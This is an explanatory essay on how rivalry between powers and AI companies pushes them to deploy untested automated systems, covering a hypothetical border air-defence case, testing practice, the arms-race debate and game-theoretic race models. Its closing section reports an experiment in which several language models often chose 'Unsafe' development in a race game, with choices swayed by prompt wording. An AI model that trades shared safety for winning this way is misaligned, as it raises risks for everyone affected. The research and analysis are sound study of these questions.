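# How Rivalry Between Great Powers Leads Them to Deploy Unproven Automated Systems, and What It Costs in Safety

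## Why rivals deploy systems before they are proven

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster because the other might get there first. Between great powers, this pressure can lead a government to put an automated system into service before anyone knows how well it works, and can lead its rival to respond by deploying one even more hastily. An automated system here means one that takes in signals, reaches a conclusion and then acts, or tells people how to act, with little human judgement in between. The subject draws on political science, game theory and weapons testing, with cases ranging from the missile-warning computers of the Cold War to the military and commercial artificial intelligence (AI) of 2026.

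### Two states and an air-defence battery

Suppose two neighbouring states, Corvia and Tesmar, distrust each other. Corvia, the leader, is ahead in radar and software, and Tesmar, the follower, is trying to catch up. Corvian engineers have built an air-defence battery that detects an incoming aircraft or missile, decides whether it is hostile and, if so, launches an interceptor within a few seconds. It performs well on the test range, but testing it with ordinary crews, in bad weather and among airliners would take another two years. Then Corvian intelligence reports that Tesmar may have a similar battery in eighteen months, and the Corvian cabinet orders its own battery to the border at once.

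A cabinet that deploys an unproven system makes a safety-performance trade-off, accepting a greater chance of harm to get a working system sooner. It hopes to gain a first-mover advantage, the benefit of fielding a technology before others do. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes two possibilities for military AI. If it grows out of commercial products, it may spread so quickly that the first user gains little. If commercial AI proves hard to adapt to war, the states that manage it first keep a larger lead, and latecomers are at a greater disadvantage. A cabinet that cannot tell which will happen has some reason to hurry.

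Tesmar's generals see Corvia's shield as a threat. A state that need not fear reprisal can attack at less risk, and Tesmar's bombers are now worth less. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whatever its intentions. Robert Jervis set the idea out in 1978. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) adds a qualification from Charles Glaser, also a political scientist: a less secure Tesmar is not in itself bad for Corvia, since it may be easier to deter. The problem is Tesmar's response, which can leave Corvia no safer than before, or worse off. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats this action and reaction as a familiar mechanism that raises the probability of war only under some conditions.

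So Tesmar hurries too, working from satellite photographs of the launchers, recordings of the radar signal and a sales brochure, but without the log of targets that the Corvian software misread. Within a year it fields a battery that looks much like the original but gives more false alarms. One night the Tesmari battery mistakes a Corvian patrol aircraft for a missile and fires. The Corvian battery detects the launch, classes it as the start of an attack and fires back, though neither government has ordered anything. This is a shared risk, because the danger created by one side's system falls on both.

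Batteries of roughly this kind exist. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2025 that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Armed forces have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. Even so, American Patriot batteries caused a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

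### What testing catches

Military testing has three stages. In development trials, engineers check the parts and then the whole system against a specification, including whether the radar has the required range, whether the software crashes and whether the interceptor launches. In operational testing, the system's real users try the finished version in realistic conditions. This catches problems such as a display that a tired crew misreads, a classifier that fails when many airliners are nearby, or a generator that nobody can repair in the field. Checks after fielding find problems that appear only with long use, including wear, rare coincidences and changes in the enemy's methods. Corvia had finished its development trials but skipped operational testing.

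Skipping tests can kill people even when the machinery is conventional. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19. Scharre rightly uses the case to show the danger of haste, but the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and no rival was about to field a tiltrotor. Programmes evidently cut tests even without a race, and a race adds to the pressures that large programmes already face. A slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

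Automated systems, especially those built on AI, are harder to test than aircraft. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained one reason in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Older military software changed in blocks every couple of years, and each block went through development tests, operational tests and then fielding. AI may need updates within hours or days, especially in wartime, so it has to be tested repeatedly. Shanahan wondered whether combat units should have their own qualified testers, because a central facility could not keep up during a war.

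Showing that a system rarely fails takes many trials. Suppose testers want to be 95 per cent confident that a battery misclassifies no more than one target in 10,000. They would need about 30,000 engagements in a row without a mistake. If *p* is the failure rate and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* falls to 0.05 after about 3/*p* trials. No army can afford to fly that many live targets, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation, which covers only the conditions its makers thought to include. Strictly, testers must also restart the count after each change to the software.

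Simulation can mislead in less obvious ways. An air-combat program from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. The agency then put it in a real aircraft, with a test pilot on board who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of CNAS told Air & Space Forces Magazine that many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers made the pilots shut it down. He recommended involving operators well before operational testing begins.

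An adversary also makes these systems hard to test before a war. Unlike weather, an enemy studies a radar in order to defeat it with decoys, jamming and corrupted data, and may save its best methods for the war itself. The enemy will also have automated systems of its own. Corvia cannot hold a joint trial with Tesmar's battery, so neither side can rehearse how their systems will interact, which matters most.

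Finance offers the closest precedent for such interactions. Trading programs that react to one another in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", which are sudden, violent price swings, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt the market automatically. Scharre points out that no regulator can impose the equivalent on states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same comparison and warns that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict before humans intervene. The analogy shows that fast automated systems can destabilise each other, but not how likely two armies' systems are to do so.

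### Why a copy may be worse than the original, or better

A follower that works from photographs and brochures can see what the leader built, but often not why. Perhaps the Corvian software ignores slow objects below a certain height because an early version kept firing at geese. Tesmari engineers, who have never seen the test records that explain this rule, may take it for an oversight and leave it out. Other knowledge was never written down, such as how an experienced technician tunes the receiver. And if Tesmar can buy only noisier components, software designed for a clean signal will misread more targets. These problems tend to damage reliability before they damage visible performance, so the copy can still hit a target drone in a demonstration for the defence minister.

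How much these gaps matter depends on the technology. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) names two fields in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades: stealth aircraft, and the machines that print the finest chip circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Those leads depend on industrial capacity, heavy investment and manufacturing skill that nobody has fully written down. Knowledge about AI spreads faster, through published papers, public access to the models and researchers who change employers. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. This is good evidence of how quickly a follower can match a capability, but it doesn't show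 whether the follower tested its system as thoroughly.

The same leakage can make a follower's system better than the leader's, because the follower can avoid the leader's dead ends and start with newer parts. If a Corvian battery shoots down an airliner, Tesmar learns of a fault that its own trials might never have revealed, and can add a check before fielding anything. All this works only if the follower can see the leader's failures, which armed forces often hide. The follower must also be willing to use the time it has saved for testing.

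Scharre told 80,000 Hours that China's military might take more risks than the American one because it feels behind, and that an order from Xi Jinping could put a drone into service whatever its failure rate. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an American government body, similarly expected Russia and China to field less rigorously tested systems. Both are American forecasts about rivals, and neither is based on Chinese test data. But the Chinese officers Scharre has met were sceptical about AI and wanted humans to supervise it.

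### The dispute over "arms race"

Many officials and journalists call this competition an AI arms race. Scharre argued in 2021 that the term was wrong. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable states, driven by their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. The United States and China arguably met his other conditions but fell far short on spending. One estimate put American defence spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. CEPA's commentary *AI and Arms Races* agrees that AI is not an arm and regards most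 talk of a race as a political tool, often for extracting more spending.

Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the competition better than "arms race", but he feared that belief in a race could do some of the damage of a real one. Commanders who expect to come second may accept risks they would otherwise refuse, until both sides are fielding accident-prone systems. He therefore advised governments to stop claiming that an arms race was under way. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that talk of a race can create one, because each side sees the other's extra investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds in a way that seems to confirm the race. They quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" means that AI does not do quite what people intend. The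 quotation shows a senior official openly putting speed first, but it is harder to establish whether he would have done so without the language of a race.

The best reply to Scharre is that Wallace's measure suits battleships better than software. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, cites a definition of an arms race that includes competition to improve weapons as well as to build more of them. By that definition, two states could race intensely while their budgets barely changed, since software can change what an existing weapon does at modest cost. Kot accepts, however, that neither country is spending abnormal sums on AI weapons, and he defends "arms race" mainly as a metaphor for states driven by fear of falling behind, in their civilian economies as much as in their armies. The metaphor seems fair, but used so broadly, the term covers most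 technological rivalries, and findings about classic arms races no longer apply to it.

Scharre still held his view in late 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that this was "clearly not an arms race" but an "adoption competition". He estimated that the American military was five to ten years behind the frontier in its use of AI, and that a gap of six to twelve months between American and Chinese laboratories therefore mattered little.

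Since then the spending figures have become less one-sided. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (April 2026) reported that the Pentagon had requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42 per cent more than the current year. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that tests and develops autonomous systems and had received $225.9 million the year before. Growth on that scale would easily pass Wallace's threshold, at least for the United States.

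Congress has not agreed to it. Only $1 billion of the group's money was in the base budget (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026), and most of the rest depended on a separate bill. In November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time to pass one (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides a total of nearly $1.1 trillion. Bloomberg's percentages imply a current budget of about $1.06 trillion, so the budget would grow by a few per cent if the two totals count roughly the same things.

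International figures also fit Wallace's definition poorly. Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, reports that American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Washington cut aid to Ukraine. East Asian spending rose by 57 per cent between 2016 and 2025, or about 5 per cent a year, which is close to Wallace's normal rate. But such totals can hide a race in one type of weapon. The same Senate draft that holds the overall budget nearly level gives the autonomous working group an additional $3 billion, about thirteen times what it received the year before.

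## How much safety a competitor gives up in formal models

Defence budgets don't show how much testing a state is willing to skip, so game theorists study that choice by reducing a race to a few numbers. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on it. The same reasoning applies to other technologies with a large reward for arriving first.

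### The basic race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score, which represents its speed, is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins and is the only one to deploy its system, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

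A working system is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's system works, a team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value of µ sets how much skill matters. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ widely, so a small cut in safety seldom changes who wins.

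Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position in AI in 2013, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

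*se*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take every precaution whenever µ/(*en*) is 1 or more. When it is below 1, doubling either enmity or the number of teams halves safety. The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals expects to lose, and a loser's recklessness has no consequences in this model.

With two teams, the chance of disaster is as follows.

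| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

In the top row, ignorant teams choose *s* = 1/2 and half of all races end in disaster. When teams know their own capability, the equilibrium becomes *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), which here is *c*/2. The strongest possible team chooses 0.5, and every other team chooses less. Weak teams gamble because they will probably lose anyway. Strong teams also have reason to cut safety. Because stronger rivals take more precautions, all the scores fall within half the range, and a small sacrifice of safety overtakes twice as many possible rivals. The stronger team wins, with an average capability of 2/3 and an average safety of 1/3, so the chance of disaster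 is 0.67.

If everyone knows both capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, which again gives a risk of 0.67.

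Halving enmity from *e* = 1 to *e* = 0.5 removes the danger for teams that know no one's capability, including their own, because their safety level, µ/(*en*), reaches 1. Teams that know only their own capability, *c*, choose a safety level of *c*/1.5, and the winner's safety averages 4/9. When teams have full information, the leader takes every precaution if the capability gap is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. In the rest, the leader is twice as safe as it was at *e* = 1. Full information leads to more safety than private information here because a leader far ahead can see that it has no need to hurry.

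In the bottom row, private knowledge is again safer than full information. A dangerous race under private knowledge requires two weak teams at once, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows, while one under full information requires only two teams close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know, but their formulas support this in every case only when the comparison is with complete ignorance.

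### When it helps to know the rival

The highest score always wins in that model, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a weighted lottery between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

exp(*mk*ᵢ) / (exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)),

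where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Take two equal states, one of which gives up 0.1 of safety. It wins 52.5 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, about 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. Low decisiveness suits a technology that nobody yet knows how to build. High decisiveness suits an improved version of something that exists, which would include many of the weapons that one power copies from another.

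Publishing both sides' capabilities has two effects in this model. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, whereas a state that knows only its own weakness has no such reason to relax, because its rival may be weak too. States that turn out to be close cut safety sharply, but only if the race is decisive enough, since cutting corners gains little when luck will probably determine the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find public information safer than private except in very decisive races. In the example they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the order reverses at a decisiveness of *m* = 6. The difference after the reversal can be small. When *m* is infinite, the case Armstrong's formulas describe, the same values give a risk of about 0.49 with either public or private information.

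Another version of the model also allows the loser's system to do harm, which brings it closer to the case of the Corvian and Tesmari batteries, which are both live on the same border. Each state's precautions still slow only that state, but their benefit is now shared with its rival. Suppose that enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, and both contribute equally to the danger. Equilibrium safety then falls to 55 per cent of its level in the version where only the winner's system can do harm, unless the cap on safety takes effect.

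Misjudging a rival can lead a state to develop a new weapon, as it did when the Allies committed themselves to an atomic bomb because they wrongly assumed that Germany was already trying to build one. Preston (2017), in a Columbia University history paper, traces the mistake to fragments of intelligence from many weak sources and says the Allies did not learn there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. They learned it from the Alsos Mission, which examined the German programme on the spot as Allied armies advanced. Earlier scientific intelligence had not been crucial, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*. German physicists, Werner Heisenberg most of all, were meanwhile worrying about an American bomb, according to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Their fear did not lead to a German crash programme.

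It is less clear what the Americans risked for speed. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, though some worry remained until the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues, drawing on a history by Ord (2022), treat the decision to go ahead as a case of putting speed before safety. But the scientists did the most important calculations, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Fear of Germany can explain why the project began and moved so fast, but not why the government would not wait in July. *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would "have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

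An example with invented numbers shows how much such a mistake could matter. With full information and *e* = 1, if the United States has a capability of 0.9 and Germany has 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and the United States chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly puts German capability at 0.8, it sees a gap of 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.1. Neither model includes errors of this kind. Competitors in both models may lack facts, but they always know the true probabilities, so the German case supports the direction of the result more than its mathematics.

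### Waiting, learning and bolder deployment

A real government can also put off the decision and learn more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Waiting makes an accident less likely, but the rival may win in the meantime.

In this model, a follower that is far behind or only moderately hostile does not rush deployment unless it catches up. Rushing would give a follower that is far behind little chance of winning, and a moderately hostile one can tolerate losing. A very hostile follower that is fairly close behind takes fewer safety precautions, because caution would probably mean losing and a gamble might succeed. If it then catches up, it no longer needs the gamble and the shared risk falls. In Armstrong's race with full information, by contrast, a wider gap never makes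 the leader less careful, and the follower gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind with unsafe choices, in an experiment with human players.

In the border dispute, this means Corvia should worry least about a Tesmar that is ten years behind. Tesmar is much more dangerous if it is two years behind and sees Corvian dominance as almost as bad as an accidental war. Export controls or sabotage could make an evenly matched rival less careful by turning it into a close follower, but they might make a distant follower give up. A government cannot use the model to tell in advance which kind of follower it faces.

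The same work finds that safety research can increase the danger through what economists call risk compensation, where people who feel better protected take greater risks. Suppose Corvia can deploy a limited version of its battery with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, or a full version with a 20 per cent chance. The cabinet chooses the limited one. Engineers then reduce the risk of the full version to 8 per cent, and the cabinet decides that its performance is now worth the danger. The risk of disaster rises from 2 per cent to 8. If the engineers had reduced the full version's risk to 1 per cent, everyone would have been safer.

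*Safety Not Guaranteed* limits this result to cases where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions. In those cases, safety work loses some or all of its benefit because it may persuade them to start. If Corvia had already put the full version on the border, cutting its risk from 20 per cent to 8 would have been a pure gain in safety. Partial improvements therefore call for caution, mainly in systems that competitors have so far considered too risky to deploy.

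### Models of the AI companies in 2026

Three groups of economists published models of races between AI companies in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether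 or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the danger when there are fewer competitors than that critical number and increase it when there are more. With few competitors, a better-funded firm may spend more on safety as well as on speed. Rationing computing power, a common proposal for slowing a race, might therefore take resources away from precautions.

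The effect of one company's restraint is less settled. UChicago News reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker response in a model of three companies that each put half their computing power into making their AI more capable. If one company cuts that share almost to nothing, the others cut theirs only to 35 per cent. This achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

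Gan also separates two reasons for haste: companies compete for commercial leadership, and each ignores the losses its risk-taking imposes on others. In the main calculation, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The shared pace that suits the companies best takes 69 months and carries a 6 per cent risk. Removing only the contest lowers the risk to 12 per cent, while removing only the neglect of others' losses lowers it to 33 per cent. The two motives multiply each other, so the share of the haste that comes from rivalry can't be given as a single figure.

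Gan assumes both the racing speed and the 75 per cent risk, which comes from a published scenario. When Gan lowers the assumed risk to 25 per cent, the common rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent, but the contest then accounts for less than half of the difference on average. The calculation also includes a milder form of risk compensation. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 per cent to 63 per cent, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent.

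Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests how competitors might stop racing without an outside rule. Two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Danger arises only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. α measures how strongly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β how strongly they shrink with its rival's. If the effective hazard, a summary of how dangerous racing is, is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only unconditional racing can last. Above (1 − *g*)α, unconditional racing breaks down and the firms can hold to a safe pace. In between, either pattern can last.

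The middle range is the most interesting for rival powers. In one example, the hazard is 0.9, between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then speeds up again, earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed. So firms facing the same hazard may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

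Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide new capability for a time *L* before deploying it, it can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes a safe pace impossible to sustain. In Armstrong's model, competitors choose once and can be harmed by learning that the race is close. Here the firms can respond to what they learn, so openness discourages cheating. This model seems to me to suit a rivalry that lasts decades, but not a one-off wartime programme.

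Even then, openness does not always help. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can only stop permanently, and suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

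### Where the assumptions fail

Several of these models assume a single prize and a single finish line, but military competition rarely has either. A Lawfare commentary argued that military AI accumulates without a fixed endpoint, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. This weakens any claim that a small lead justifies a large risk, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* earn profits continuously and never reach a finish, yet they may still race forever. Removing the finish line mainly makes restraint possible, because each side can punish the other later.

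Competitors may also deploy too slowly when there is no single prize. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead to premature deployment, but that firms may instead wait to learn from a rival's experience at no cost. Tesmar would be doing this if it waited to see how the Corvian battery performed. A model with one winner and no second chances excludes this kind of waiting by assumption.

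The assumption that a state is a single decision-maker is a more serious problem. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as an example of private information driving a dangerous race. But the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. If fear of falling behind had been the whole cause, the correction should have slowed the programme. The Air Force wanted more missiles, which made it an unreliable source for the Soviet total, and the factories, budgets and careers tied to the programme remained after the estimate changed. The case is also better evidence of a build-up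 than of skipped tests.

Safety need not slow a project, either. In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, and the top row of the table would change from 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67 to the bottom row's 0, 0.33 and 0.42. None of these works measures that reduction for a real weapon. Some kinds of testing may even improve a weapon's performance, since a battery that fires on friendly aircraft is less effective as well as dangerous. The trade-off is most realistic where trials take time that a government thinks it doesn't have, as with the two further years of testing that the Corvian cabinet refused.

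## What people and AI models do in experimental races

The formal models describe what a calculating competitor would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people do by paying pairs of strangers to play rival technology companies. They had publicly registered two predicted effects before collecting data, and neither appeared. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general taste for risk did not predict how they raced. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development comes from analyses the researchers added after these predictions failed.

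### The rules, and one race by hand

In each round both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same moment. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also pays a small sum in an experimental currency:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so the expected length is nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and players who tie split the prize. Only players who win or tie can then suffer a setback, which makes them lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

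Suppose Ann and Ben play five rounds with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann earns | Ben earns | Total steps, Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 and 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3 and 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 and 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 and 6 |

Ann wins by half a step and holds 108.4 units. She chose Unsafe in three rounds out of five, so her chance of a setback is 0.6 × 3/5, or 36 per cent, and she would keep about 69 units on average. Ben keeps 6.6. If Ann had chosen Safe in round 4, they would have tied with 57 units and a 24 per cent risk each, and each would have kept about 43 units on average. Her extra Unsafe move therefore raised her average by 26 units and left Ben 37 worse off. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the move would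 have left her with more on average, about 50 units instead of 36. Losing is almost as bad as a setback in this game, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the formal models.

Choosing Unsafe earns more than choosing Safe in every round, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn more per round than two Safe ones. Its only disadvantage is the risk of a setback. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − maximum risk), which is 61 units at 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Mutual caution is better for the pair once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent, but it is easy to exploit. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the whole prize against a rival who always chooses Safe, with a 10 per cent chance of a setback even in the riskiest group.

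### What the players did

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. From the second round on, players in both the 60 per cent and the 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. When earnings strongly influence copying, Unsafe play in the model is very common up to a maximum risk of about 60 per cent and falls sharply above that. At 90 per cent, the best response to a reckless rival is to stay half a step behind, because only winners can suffer a setback. The model came close to the players' behaviour only when the researchers greatly reduced the influence of earnings and added more random switching.

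A third group, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The researchers added it after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Its rate differs significantly from both of theirs in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk. Those controls matter because the groups played at different times and each had a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of this third group, but only 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

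The researchers measured each player's taste for risk by asking them to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. These choices barely predicted who would play Unsafe.

They then looked for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, all from the second round or later. The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor. In their fullest regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time. Other versions of the regression give odds up to 2.4 times as high.

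The estimate is smaller in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that model the odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, and the larger estimates may partly reflect that rather than a response to the other player's last move. The estimated effect of a player's own last move also depends on the method. It is negligible in the main regressions, but in the registered model players who had just chosen Unsafe were clearly less likely to choose it again.

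The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. In the fullest regression, each step a player is ahead cuts the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but only when both players have just chosen Safe. After both have chosen Unsafe, the same regression implies that being ahead raises those odds. The reduction loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's choice in round 1, and in two simpler versions players who are ahead appear slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

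The experiment therefore supports the idea that one competitor's recklessness provokes recklessness in others more strongly than it supports the formal models' predictions about the danger of close and hostile followers. But Fernández Domingos and Han point out that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so their figures show associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

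### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Humans chose it 56 per cent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini Flash models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time. All but the two Claude models are small or fast versions, not their makers' most capable systems.

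People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped the opening rounds by similarity and found eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven, while every Opus 5 race followed one of two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. In both cases, that choice earns a pair more. The Gemini models also became more cautious as the risk rose, though less abruptly, and the two OpenAI models did not respond consistently. In one respect, Sonnet 5 was the model closest to people, as its rival's last move was the best predictor of its own next move.

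The wording of the prompt could outweigh all these differences. Describing a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An average for language models therefore means little without the exact instructions they were given.

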